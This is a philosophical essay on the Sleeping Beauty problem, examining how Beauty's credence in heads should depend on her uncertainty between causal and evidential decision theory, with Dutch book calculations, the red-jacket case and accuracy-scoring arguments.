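Averaging also requires a common unit of value. Moral theories may value different things, so it is hard to say whether breaking a promise is worse according to one theory than losing a life is according to another. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for EDT and CDT. The two differ only over which probabilities to use, so their calculations should share one value function, and a dollar should be worth the same to Beauty in both.

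One could object that this choice of scale favours EDT, because correlated choices raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. Suppose the open box holds one dose of a cure and the closed box holds ten doses or none, again with a 99 per cent reliable predictor. Taking one box is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, and taking both is better by one life under CDT. An agent who averages with only 1 per cent confidence in EDT takes both. But if her choice also made it 1 percentage point more likely that each of 1,025 other people facing the same boxes would choose as she did, the higher stakes under EDT would reverse her decision.

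The objection has a parallel in population ethics. If total and average utilitarianism agree about the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism has higher stakes in every larger world and always dominates a hedger's choices. The paper replies that the stakes under EDT do not always grow in this way, and gives the example of an evil twin. The boxes now contain money for charity, $10,000 in the open one and $20,000 or nothing in the closed one. The twin always chooses as the agent does, faces half the amounts, and gives his winnings to a cause that cancels out her donations dollar for dollar. This reduces the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800 but leaves them at $10,000 under CDT.

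This is a good answer to the charge that the scale is biased. It does not help much with Sleeping Beauty, where the correlated chooser is always Beauty herself, spending the same money, so every extra awakening raises the stakes under EDT.

### The credence that prevents a sure loss

Combining meta expected value with thirder odds gives the belief that Beauty needs. Neither Briggs nor MacAskill and colleagues make the calculation, but it is short. Let h be her credence in heads, and consider a bet that pays x on heads and y on tails each time she wakes. Compared with refusing,

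under CDT, accepting is worth hx + (1 − h)y,

under EDT, accepting is worth hx + 2(1 − h)y.

Averaging these with weights 1 − p and p gives

hx + (1 + p)(1 − h)y.

At thirder odds she accepts exactly when x + 2y is positive, so y must count for twice as much as x. That requires (1 + p)(1 − h) = 2h, and therefore

h = (1 + p) ÷ (3 + p).

She must have this credence, because if y counts for more or less than twice as much as x, a bookmaker can combine a waking bet with a Sunday bet so that she loses whatever the outcome.

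The table compares this credence with the plain average of the two pure answers, (1 − p)/3 + p/2, and with the credence she needs if she follows her favourite theory instead of averaging.

| Weight on EDT (p) | Credence needed when averaging theories | Plain average of 1/3 and 1/2 | Credence needed under My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.375 | 1/3 |
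| 0.5 | 3/7, or 0.429 | 5/12, or 0.417 | depends on the tie-breaker |
| 0.75 | 0.467 | 0.458 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The plain average is what most people would guess, and it is never wrong by more than about 0.012. That is still enough for a sure loss. Take p = 0.5 and a credence of 5/12, and let the bookmaker offer these bets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$20.30 | −$20.20 |
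| Bet at each awakening | −$20.50 | +$10.00 |
| Number of awakenings | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The Sunday bet is worth 5 cents. The waking bet is worth −$2.71 under CDT and +$3.13 under EDT, which averages to 21 cents. She therefore accepts it and loses 20 cents overall, however the coin lands. With a credence of 3/7, the waking bet would have been worth −21 cents and she would have refused it. Multiplying the stakes by a thousand would raise the loss to $200.

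An undecided agent should average the odds. A thirder's odds on heads are 1 to 2, or 0.5, and a halfer's are 1 to 1. The midpoint is 0.75, or 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7. For any p, the credence she needs has odds of (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 1.

Beauty can keep the plain average and avoid the loss if each theory uses its own credence. She would value a bet under EDT with a credence of 1/2 in heads, value it under CDT with a credence of 1/3, and then average the two values. Both of Briggs's pairings lead to exactly the same bets, so she bets at thirder odds whatever p is. This procedure fits DiGiovanni's description of the natural response rather well. But Beauty then has no single credence in heads that guides her choices, because she calculates with two and her overall credence of 5/12 doesn't affect her bets.

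The formula also depends on the common scale. Someone might think that EDT should not gain influence merely because Beauty wakes twice, and so count each dollar in EDT's calculation as 50 cents. Beauty would then need a credence of 1/(3 − p), which is 2/5 at p = 0.5 instead of 3/7. The case for treating a dollar as a dollar seems stronger to me than the case for discounting it, but it concerns how to compare decision theories rather than how the coin landed.

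Under My Favourite Theory, by contrast, Beauty's credence stays at 1/3 while p is below 0.5 and jumps to 1/2 once p is above it. Most changes in p therefore leave her credence unchanged, but a slight change across 0.5 moves it by a sixth. At p = 0.4, she needs a credence of 0.41 if she averages and 0.33 if she follows her favourite theory. If she is unsure which policy is right, the regress problem for hedging also affects what her credence should be.

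### A thousand awakenings

With two awakenings on tails, her credence always lies between a third and a half, and someone might tolerate that much movement. The range widens quickly with more awakenings. If tails means N of them, a bet's payoff on tails counts once under CDT and N times under EDT, and thirder odds require x + Ny to be positive. The same steps as before give

h = (1 + p(N − 1)) ÷ (N + 1 + p(N − 1)).

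| Awakenings on tails (N) | p = 0 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.355 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.160 | 0.355 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.334 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

With a thousand awakenings, a woman who is certain of CDT needs a credence of 1/1,001 in heads. If she instead gives EDT a 1 per cent chance of being right, she needs a credence about eleven times as high. With a million awakenings, the ratio is almost ten thousand. As N grows, the formula approaches p/(1 + p), which is close to p when p is small. Someone who gives EDT a 1 per cent chance would therefore give heads a chance of about 1 per cent too, although the coin is fair and has no connection with decision theory.

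As in the wager, a thousand correlated choices multiply the stakes under EDT by a thousand, so even a small weight on EDT has a large effect on how she bets, which her credence has to offset. A weight of about one in a thousand is enough to double the pure thirder's answer. If MacAskill and colleagues are right that nobody should be close to certain of CDT, hardly anyone could hold that answer in such a case.

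This result also depends largely on the common scale. If Beauty divided every value under EDT by a thousand to cancel the effect of the extra awakenings, the same move from p = 0 to p = 0.01 would raise the credence she needs by about 1 per cent of its previous value. The plain average of the pure answers would also no longer be a good approximation. At p = 0.5 it gives heads a credence of 0.25, but she would need 0.33.

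### Red jackets

So far Beauty has cared equally about money won on either day, and has been certain that she makes the same choice on both. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a case in which neither condition is guaranteed. Ten people close their eyes in a room. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person in a red jacket may then accept a deal that pays her $(1 + C) if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. You see that your own jacket is red, but you cannot see anyone else.

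Before the toss, each person's expected gain from a policy of accepting is

1/2 × 1/10 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × 1,

which is negative when C is less than 9. Suppose C is 4, so that the deal pays $5 on heads. Accepting it costs each person 25 cents on average. Yet someone who sees her red jacket, keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 and thinks only of her own money will value the deal at $2.50 − $0.50, or $2, and take it.

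DiGiovanni stipulates that anyone given a red jacket would have the same evidence as you. This matters because a woman who could identify herself by name would have ordinary evidence for tails. The chance that she in particular gets a jacket is 1/10 on heads and 1 on tails, so conditionalization alone would lower her credence in heads to 1/11.

He uses the case to argue against pairing EDT with the Halfer Rule. That pairing works when an agent counts the losses of everyone who chooses as she does. A follower of EDT in a red jacket might not count all those losses. The other nine deliberate in the same way, but unconscious differences could lead some of them to choose differently. She also might not care what happens to them, since two people can think exactly the same selfish thoughts and want different things.

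Both possibilities fit into the earlier formula. Let r be the amount by which her accepting raises the probability that another person in a red jacket accepts, from 0 to 1. Let a be the value she puts on a dollar of someone else's money, compared with a dollar of her own. On tails, accepting costs her $1 under either theory. Under EDT it is also evidence of losses to nine other people, which she counts as 9 × r × a dollars. Averaging over the theories, the cost on tails is 1 + 9q, where

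q = p × r × a.

The deal is then worth h(1 + C) − (1 − h)(1 + 9q) to her. For her to accept only when C is above 9, her credence in heads has to be

h = (1 + 9q) ÷ (11 + 9q).

| | p | r | a | q | Credence needed in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of EDT, choices matched, fully altruistic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Certain of EDT, choices matched, selfish | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Certain of CDT, fully altruistic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
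| Certain of EDT, choices loosely matched, fully altruistic | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Undecided, choices matched, fully altruistic | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Undecided, choices fairly well matched, half altruistic | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

What she should believe depends only on the product q, so doubting EDT has the same effect as caring less about other people. If a committed follower of EDT came to care more about her nine companions, she would have to raise her credence in heads from 1/11 towards 1/2, even though she had learned nothing about the coin or the jackets.

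If she disliked the others enough, no credence would work, because the formula would require one below 0 or above 1. This happens when q is below −1/9, as it would be if she were certain of EDT, sure that everyone chose alike, and valued each dollar another person lost at more than 1/9 of a dollar. Accepting on tails would then look like a gain to her, because nine people she dislikes would lose money too.

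Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, had already objected that the Dutch book arguments of Hitchcock and Briggs make hidden assumptions about how much Beauty's different selves value one another. He remarks that it isn't obvious she would give up a chocolate on Monday so that her Tuesday self could have three. He considers a coupon that is sold at every awakening and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A Beauty who adds up the winnings of all her selves should buy it for anything under 67p, while one who cares about their average winnings should pay no more than 50p. Selfish Beauties differ in the same way, depending on whether they identify with a particular body or with whoever has their psychology.

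Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems and that one should look for the right decision directly. But his Beauty who cares about averages doesn't need an unusual credence. If she follows EDT, a credence of 1/2 makes her value the coupon at 50p. If she follows CDT, she counts a purchase on tails as raising the average by only half of what she gains, so a credence of 1/3 also gives 50p. Briggs recommends these same credences to followers of each theory, whatever they care about. Caring about averages therefore changes the odds Beauty should accept but not the credence she needs, whereas in the red-jacket case selfishness changes the belief.

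### Limiting the argument to impartial agents

DiGiovanni calls his opponents pragmatists because they judge a rule for updating by the acts it leads to. Their best reply to the red-jacket example is that the argument was never meant for people like those in it. DiGiovanni himself notes that the proof that EDT works with the Halfer Rule requires that the people who share an agent's evidence are exactly those who act as she does, and that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own. If both conditions hold, r and a are 1, q equals p, and the formula no longer depends on her preferences.

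The reply is a fair defense of the proof. A case that breaks a theorem's assumptions doesn't refute it, and the assumptions are natural for Beauty, whose two awakenings share a bank account. But a selfish woman in a red jacket still needs some credence in heads. If pragmatists give her the credence that leads to good bets, she gets 1/11, while the altruistic follower of EDT in the next cubicle, who has the same evidence, gets 1/2. If they give her 1/2 because that would suit an impartial follower of EDT, she takes the $5 deal, and the credence loses the practical benefit that was supposed to justify it. They could say instead that her evidence determines her credence. But the altruist has the same evidence, so it would presumably determine the altruist's credence too, regardless of the bets.

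Pragmatists could also point out that every Dutch book argument idealises. The usual ones assume an agent who values each extra dollar equally, which nobody quite does. But their conclusions still hold when that assumption is relaxed. A person who cares little for money still should not have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. In the red-jacket case, relaxing the idealisation changes the conclusion. A committed follower of EDT needs a credence of 0.45 in heads if r and a are both 0.9, and 0.25 if both are 0.5. Few people value a stranger's dollar at even half of their own, so the ideal case is a poor guide to what most people should believe.

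DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that such reasoning is backwards. On his view, beliefs and values are reasons for preferences, and preferences are reasons for choices, so one should not revise a belief to get a better pattern of choices. He accepts that this would arguably undermine most Dutch book arguments, including ones that many philosophers want to keep, so pragmatists can reasonably reject his ordering. But limiting their argument to impartial agents answers only his objection about preferences. Ten perfect altruists whose choices always match would still need a credence in heads that rises from 1/11 to 1/2 as their confidence moves from CDT to EDT.

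## Changing one's mind about rationality and learning about the world

Suppose the researchers leave the same essay beside Beauty's bed each time they wake her. She knows that it shows whether CDT or EDT is right, but she doesn't yet know which, and she gives EDT a weight of 0.5. Its author finished it long before the toss and doesn't mention coins. If Beauty averages the theories, she needs a credence of 3/7 in heads before reading it to avoid being open to a sure loss. After reading it, she needs a credence of 1/2 if EDT is right and 1/3 if CDT is right.

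This case seems similar to that of a juror who loses trust in the chief witness, but the comparison helps only if the essay is evidence about the coin in the way that the witness's reliability is evidence about the crime.

### Evidence that favours neither side

Conditionalization is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

new odds on H = old odds on H × Cr(E | H) ÷ Cr(E | not H)

Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely on one than on the other. Suppose a juror starts at even odds and thinks that the witness would accuse the defendant with probability 0.9 if he were guilty and 0.1 if he were innocent. The accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 9, so her credence in guilt rises to 0.9. If she then learns that the witness would have accused him either way, the accusation no longer supports guilt over innocence, and her credence returns to 0.5. Her trust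 in the witness is a factual belief about how closely the accusation depends on the defendant's guilt.

The essay, by contrast, was just as likely to favour EDT if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and Beauty's odds on heads should stay at 3 to 4. Conditionalizing would bring her to even odds only if she thought the essay was a third more likely to favour EDT on heads than on tails, and nothing connects the toss with the argument in that way.

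Her bets also suggest that she has learned nothing about the coin. Suppose the bookmaker offers her, at each awakening, a ticket that pays $30 if the coin landed heads. Before she reads the essay, when her credence in heads is 3/7 and she is undecided between CDT and EDT, she will pay anything under $10. Her limit is still $10 if the essay converts her to CDT and a credence of 1/3, or to EDT and a credence of 1/2. Ordinary information about a coin changes what a person will pay for a ticket on heads, whereas the essay changes Beauty's credence without changing any of her prices.

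A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* explains why with an analogy. A painter who wants purple can add red before or after the blue, but doing both spoils the colour. Similarly, Beauty can count the second awakening in either the probability or the payoff, but not both. On this account, the essay is only about where she should put the extra factor of 2. DiGiovanni replies that SIA concerns what the world is like and EDT concerns how to act, so they are not two ways of doing the same thing. His reply is persuasive if a credence in heads is an opinion about a coin. If it is just one factor in a betting price, changing it is harmless, but then it is hard to say what a follower of CDT who answers 1/3 and a follower of EDT who answers 1/2 disagree about.

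Still, a change of belief can be reasonable even when conditionalization does not explain it. For example, a juror might hear that the defendant's DNA matches a sample from the crime scene, and that one innocent person in 10,000 would match by chance. There is no other evidence, and 100,000 other people in the city could have done it. She concludes that he is almost certainly guilty. A statistician then points out that about ten innocent people in the city would match too, so her credence in his guilt should be about 1/11. She has corrected a mistake in how she handled her evidence without learning anything new about the crime, since the statistician's point is equally sound whether or not the defendant is guilty.

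Tracking is easier to defend as a correction of this kind than as learning. But the statistician's point is about how strongly a match supports guilt, whereas the essay by Beauty's bed is about which acts to choose. An essay that established the Thirder Rule would be comparable to the statistician's point, and nobody would be surprised if an undecided Beauty moved to 1/3 after reading it. The essay by her bed affects her credence only if credence and decision theory must together produce safe bets, and DiGiovanni rejects that requirement.

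### A coin toss as evidence about rationality

Someone might insist that the truth of EDT really does make heads more likely, 1/2 as against 1/3. Evidence works in both directions, so heads would then make EDT more likely to be true. If Beauty starts at p = 0.5 and sees that the coin landed heads,

new p = (0.5 × 1/2) ÷ (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.6.

Seeing that the coin had landed heads would have made her more confident that one should take a single box in Newcomb's problem, and seeing tails would have lowered her confidence to about 0.43. But if the researchers had tossed the coin on Sunday and shown it to her then, she would have learned nothing about rationality from it, because followers of both theories give heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday.

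A defender of tracking can avoid this result by holding that Beauty ought to have a credence of 1/2 in heads if EDT is correct, but not that her credence in heads conditional on EDT being correct should be 1/2. Only the conditional credence would make the outcome of the coin toss evidence about decision theory. Similarly, in the DNA case, the juror ought to have a credence of 1/11 in guilt if the statistician is right, but a later confession would not suggest that the statistician was wrong.

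However, the norm alone does not give Beauty a reason to change her credence by conditionalizing. If she does not think heads is more likely given EDT, her credence in heads given that the essay favours EDT is still 3/7, so she needs some other rule to move to 1/2.

### Expecting to change one's mind

A person who conditionalizes cannot expect her credence to move in one direction rather than the other. Her present credence is already the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is:

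Cr(H) = Cr(E) × Cr(H | E) + Cr(not E) × Cr(H | not E)

Beauty breaks this rule. Before she opens the essay, her credence is 3/7, but she expects it to average 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 5/12, after she reads it. The expected fall is only 1/84, but if tails meant a thousand awakenings, her credence would start at 0.334 and she would expect it to fall to 0.25. The gap arises because EDT has the higher stakes when she averages the theories. Her credence of 3/7 is the average she would get by giving EDT a weight of 4/7, but she gives it a weight of only 1/2 when she predicts what the essay will conclude.

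She could start with a credence of 5/12 and have no expected drift, but that is the credence with which she lost 20 cents however the coin landed. As long as a dollar counts equally under both theories, no credence avoids both the drift and the loss.

A different exchange rate would avoid both. If Beauty counted each dollar in EDT's calculation as 75 cents, the credence that protected her would be the plain average of 1/3 and 1/2, whatever p was. But the rate would have to change with the experiment. It would be 55 cents if tails meant ten awakenings, and barely more than 50 if it meant a thousand. There is no obvious reason for the comparison between the theories to vary this way, apart from wanting to remove the drift.

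It is less clear that the drift is irrational. A thirder who follows CDT has a credence of 1/2 on Sunday and knows that it will be 1/3 when she wakes, so she cannot object to every foreseen change of mind. She can say that waking puts her in a new position and gives her self-locating evidence, whereas Beauty stays in the same bed while she reads, just as unsure what day it is. The drift does set tracking apart from ordinary learning, but a bookmaker cannot exploit it by offering Beauty bets on the coin at every awakening, because her prices for those bets never change.

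### When a view about rationality is evidence

Sometimes a person's opinions about decision theory really are evidence about the world. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and an agent who is 70 per cent sure that she will act on EDT and take only the closed box. Otherwise she will take both. Her credence that the closed box is full should be

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

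If she were only 20 per cent sure that she would act on EDT, her credence that the box contains the money should be 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.206. This almost matches her confidence that she will act on EDT, which is unsurprising because the predictor decided whether to fill the box by studying her.

Learning about the world should also change beliefs about what the agent will choose. A friend who shared her opinions and then saw the million in the box should raise his credence that she will take one box from 0.7 to more than 0.99. The agent does not expect her own credence that the million is there to rise or fall on average. She expects it to be 0.99 or 0.01 once she has made up her mind. Weighted by how likely she thinks each choice is, these average to 0.696, her present credence.

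The relevant claim here is "I will act on EDT", which is a prediction about a person, rather than "EDT is correct", which is a claim about what people ought to do. Someone can be confident of one and not the other. A convinced follower of EDT who knows that she always loses her nerve and takes both boxes should expect the closed box to be empty. The two claims can also differ in probability for an agent who averages the theories, weighting each by her confidence in it. With £1,000 in the open box and a possible £1,000,000 in the closed one, taking one box is better by £979,000 under EDT and worse by £1,000 under CDT, so she will take one box whenever her confidence in EDT is above about 0.001. If she gives EDT only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and knows how she decides, she should be 99 per cent confident that the closed box is full.

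In Sleeping Beauty, neither claim is evidence about heads. Nobody predicted Beauty's bets and arranged the toss accordingly, and Briggs's proof assumes that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about how the coin landed.

Even in Newcomb's problem, philosophers disagree about whether an agent should use predictions of her own choice while she is still making it. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, illustrates the difficulty with a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, depending on a very reliable prediction of where he will be. If he is confident that he will stay, he should be confident that Death will be in Damascus, so if he follows CDT, he has a reason to ride to Aleppo. But once he is confident that he will ride, he has the same kind of reason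 to stay.

Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", a slogan Alan Hájek has criticised. Borchert's complaint about self-prediction is narrower. He agrees with James Joyce that nobody should reason from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this", and he thinks that relying on self-prediction in cases like these amounts to the same mistake. Joyce denies that it does, because the man in Damascus acts on his belief about where Death is. 0.696 is therefore least controversial as the opinion of an onlooker, or of the agent before she starts to deliberate.

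### From evidence to decision theory

Borchert also argues for a dependence in the opposite direction from tracking, in which the right decision theory may depend on the nature of evidence. His main example is a puzzle by Spencer and Wells. An agent can take either an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, predicted that she would take a particular box, it put all $100 in the other one. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. People who choose a box nearly always get nothing, so Spencer and Wells hold that only taking the envelope is rational. But whatever the agent's credences about where the money is, the causal expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and CDT never recommends the envelope.

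Borchert replies that the agent has no basis for exact credences about how the predictor divided the money. Some evidence is too unspecific to support an exact credence. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no particular number is the right credence that toothpaste will come next. If the evidence about the boxes is like this, an agent who respects it cannot calculate what they are worth under CDT, so CDT does not forbid choosing the envelope. If an agent invents precise credences and loses money, the fault lies with her credences rather than with CDT. Whether the puzzle refutes CDT therefore depends on whether evidence can be unspecific. In a footnote, Borchert suggests that Briggs's work supports the same general point, because it connects the two answers in Sleeping Beauty with the two decision theories.

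This suggests a more natural use for Briggs's pairing. If Beauty accepted it and then found a compelling argument for the Thirder Rule, she would have a reason to lean towards CDT. She would be inferring one norm from another, without treating the coin as evidence about rationality. But tracking requires inferring an opinion about the coin from a theory of choice. Borchert's argument does not support that inference, because he first asks which credences the evidence justifies and only then judges the decision theories.

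### Whether any other domain works this way

DiGiovanni says he can think of no other domain where beliefs should track normative uncertainty. In a footnote, he quotes Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that writers on anthropics adjust their beliefs in order to bet a certain way, "instead of just, you know, betting that way". DiGiovanni makes a similar point in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, where he describes a friend who goes to a casino to play a new dice game. The friend cannot work out the odds but feels strongly that he should play, so he gives a higher probability to the outcomes in which he wins. This is a caricature, since Briggs has an argument for thirder odds and the friend has only a feeling, but both decide what to bet on before they decide what to believe.

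Many philosophers think that practical matters can affect what one ought to believe. According to pragmatic encroachment, practical matters change how much evidence a belief needs to be justified. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, use a well-known pair of cases by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. In one, a man at a station in Boston tells you that your train stops at Foxboro, and you hardly care whether it does. In the other, you overhear the same thing when your career depends on reaching Foxboro quickly. Many people judge that you may believe it in the first case but not in the second, though your evidence is equally good in both.

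This need not involve any change in credence. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) examines an account on which to believe something is to have a credence above a threshold that varies with practical factors. You could be 90 per cent confident in both cases, but need 85 per cent to believe when little is at stake and 99 per cent when your career is. Tracking requires Beauty's credence itself to change, so this kind of encroachment is no precedent for it. Gao, in *Credal Pragmatism*, distinguishes the threshold view from one on which practical factors affect the credence itself. That view would be a closer precedent, but the stakes at the station are facts about your situation, whereas p measures your doubt about a norm.

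Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, come closest to a counterexample, because in their model moral doubt does change a credence. A student tells you that a classmate assaulted her. You know that, of 100 such reports in your state last year, colleges disciplined the accused in 70. You feel the force of a norm against condemning the innocent and of another in favour of believing victims, but you are not sure how to weigh them. Two numbers, α and β, represent your view of the two kinds of error. If n past cases include t guilty people, your credence that this classmate is guilty should be

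(α + t) ÷ (α + β + n).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the colleges disciplined everyone who was guilty and nobody else. If you are certain that α is 10 and β is 20, which reflects a greater fear of condemning the innocent, your credence is 80/130, or 0.61 as Babic and Johnson King give it. They then suppose that you are uncertain about α and β, with your estimates centred on the same values. On the same evidence, your credence rises to 0.64 with modest uncertainty and 0.68 with a great deal.

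So DiGiovanni's claim is too strong if it means that nobody has defended anything similar elsewhere. But he says only that he can think of no domain where such tracking makes sense, and he could reject this model too. It would help his case that the model treats disciplinary records as evidence about ethics, much as the coin became evidence about rationality. This happens because the model treats α and β as unknown quantities and updates them on the data along with everything else. Learning that colleges disciplined 70 per cent of the accused therefore makes you less inclined to think that condemning the innocent is the worse error, which raises your credence from 0.61.

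The moral numbers also have less influence as evidence accumulates. With 700 guilty in 1,000 cases, the fixed values of α and β would give a credence of 0.69, close to the observed frequency of 0.70. In Sleeping Beauty, by contrast, adding awakenings on tails makes the credence depend more on p.

### When the evidence leaves a choice

Briggs's conclusion might be easier to accept if Beauty's evidence permitted more than one credence. Epistemic permissivism is the view that the same evidence can justify more than one attitude. Quanbeck and Worsnip apply this view to outright belief, and hold that a person may choose between the permitted attitudes on practical grounds. If this extends to credences, Beauty's self-locating evidence might permit a credence of either 1/3 or 1/2, and she could choose the one that suits her decision theory.

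This would answer one common objection to practical reasons for belief. An offer of $1,000,000 cannot directly persuade anyone that 2 + 2 = 5, and someone who managed to believe it would be ignoring decisive evidence. But if Beauty's evidence left both answers open, she would not be ignoring it.

But the evidence would have to permit many more credences than those two answers. An undecided agent may need any credence between 1/3 and 1/2, and with a thousand awakenings on tails she may need anything from 1/1,001 to 1/2. Evidence that permits both near certainty of tails and an even chance hardly constrains belief. Most thirders and halfers would also deny that the other side's answer is permissible.

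Practical reasons would not make beliefs depend on quite the right thing either. A credence of 1/3 is useful because it protects someone who bets as CDT recommends. It would protect her just as well if she were certain that EDT was correct but knew she would keep betting as CDT recommends out of habit. Her practical reason for the belief depends on how she will act, as in Newcomb's problem, and not on which theory is correct.

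### Whether a rational person can be unsure

Tracking matters only for someone who is unsure about decision theory, and philosophers dispute whether a fully rational person could be unsure about it. Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality, a claim he calls the Fixed Point Thesis. By contrast, a person with misleading evidence can rationally hold a false belief about the number of books in a library. The thesis applies to requirements on choice as well as on belief, but only to truths about them that one can know by reasoning alone.

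Titelbaum argues from the Akratic Principle, which holds that it is always irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose rationality required a woman to intend to take both boxes but permitted her to believe that this intention was irrational. If she had both the intention and the belief, she would violate the principle, so rationality cannot permit the belief. It follows that nobody's total evidence can justify a false conclusion about rationality. Even if the essay by Beauty's bed made a brilliant case for the wrong theory, she would be irrational to believe that theory.

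The thesis rules out false beliefs about rationality but does not require true ones, so Beauty may suspend judgment, and having p = 0.5 does not directly violate it. However, Titelbaum compares the thesis with the usual Bayesian requirement to be certain of every logical truth. If a similar requirement applied to decision theory, p would have to be 0 or 1, and anyone who needed a credence of 3/7 would already have made a mistake.

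That would remove the dependence on confidence but not on decision theory. If CDT were correct, Briggs's pairing would presumably give everyone a credence of 1/3 in heads, including people who still followed EDT. Those people would accept Briggs's bets and lose about $5 however the coin landed. Titelbaum could blame their decision theory, but Briggs justified the rule by its protection against sure losses, and it would now expose some people to one.

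In *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, Field (2019) rejects the Fixed Point Thesis, arguing that a belief about any subject, including rationality, can be both rational and mistaken. Titelbaum himself allows that rationality may demand only what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to the agent. After half a century of disagreement about Newcomb's problem, it is hard to maintain that the truth about CDT and EDT is obvious to anyone. So Beauty may be reasonable to remain at p = 0.5, and while she does, she still needs a credence in heads.

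## Choosing beliefs for their accuracy

So far, the reason for Beauty to have a particular credence has been that a bookmaker could exploit her otherwise. Someone who thinks money is irrelevant could instead judge her credence only by how close it comes to the truth. Briggs also makes the argument this way and reaches the same pairing, CDT with 1/3 and EDT with 1/2.

### Scoring a credence

The usual measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth value of the proposition, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If Beauty's credence in heads is 0.4, her score is 0.4², or 0.16, if the coin landed tails and 0.6², or 0.36, if it landed heads.

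The Brier score squares the distance between forecast and truth so that forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain is 80 per cent likely. If his score were the distance itself, he would expect 0.32 for announcing 0.8 and only 0.2 for announcing 1, so he would do better to announce 1. Under the Brier score he expects 0.16 for announcing 0.8 and 0.2 for announcing 1, so he does better to announce 0.8. A measure under which a person always expects her own credence to score best is called strictly proper.

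### Adding up and averaging

Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, noticed that this method gives two answers in Sleeping Beauty. If the coin lands tails, Beauty holds her credence twice, and the answer depends on whether one adds the two scores or averages them. Let h be her credence in heads at each awakening.

Expected total inaccuracy is ½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h², which is lowest when 1 − h = 2h, so h = 1/3.

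Expected average inaccuracy is ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest when 1 − h = h, so h = 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

The result does not depend on squaring. An Alignment Forum post, *Sleeping Beauty*, extends it to every strictly proper measure.

Kierland and Monton offer a reason for each goal. Beauty may want all her opinions to be accurate, in which case both tails awakenings count in full. Or she may care only about the opinion she has now. Since she cannot tell which awakening this is, her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy on tails is the average over the two awakenings. Kierland and Monton find neither reason conclusive and hold that both goals are permissible. In a footnote, they compare the two answers to one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but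 they do not assign either goal to a decision theory. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes quotes Richard Pettigrew, who had seen no argument for preferring one goal and found it hard to imagine one.

### Matching the measures to the theories

Briggs argues by asking which measure would reward Beauty for a credence that her evidence does not warrant. Her belief at one awakening does not cause her belief at the other, so if she follows CDT, each awakening should count for the same amount and she should add the errors. Averaging would halve the penalty for each error when the coin lands tails, which would encourage her to give tails too little credence. If she follows EDT, her belief now is decisive evidence that she has the same belief at the other awakening, so an error on tails already counts as two. Adding would count the second error again, so she should average.

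One can object that a decision theory is about how to pursue one's aims and leaves open what those aims are. A follower of EDT might want accurate beliefs on both mornings. Suppose she uses Sunday's probabilities, as Briggs does. Adopting h now is evidence of two errors of size h² on tails, so she minimises the total and arrives at 1/3. A follower of CDT with the same aim can affect only the belief she is forming now, so tails counts once for her and she arrives at 1/2. Briggs pairs the theories with the opposite answers. Kim (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Current Chance Evidential Immodest Dominance Axiom*, reports a reviewer making a similar point about CDT, but sets it aside for lack of space.

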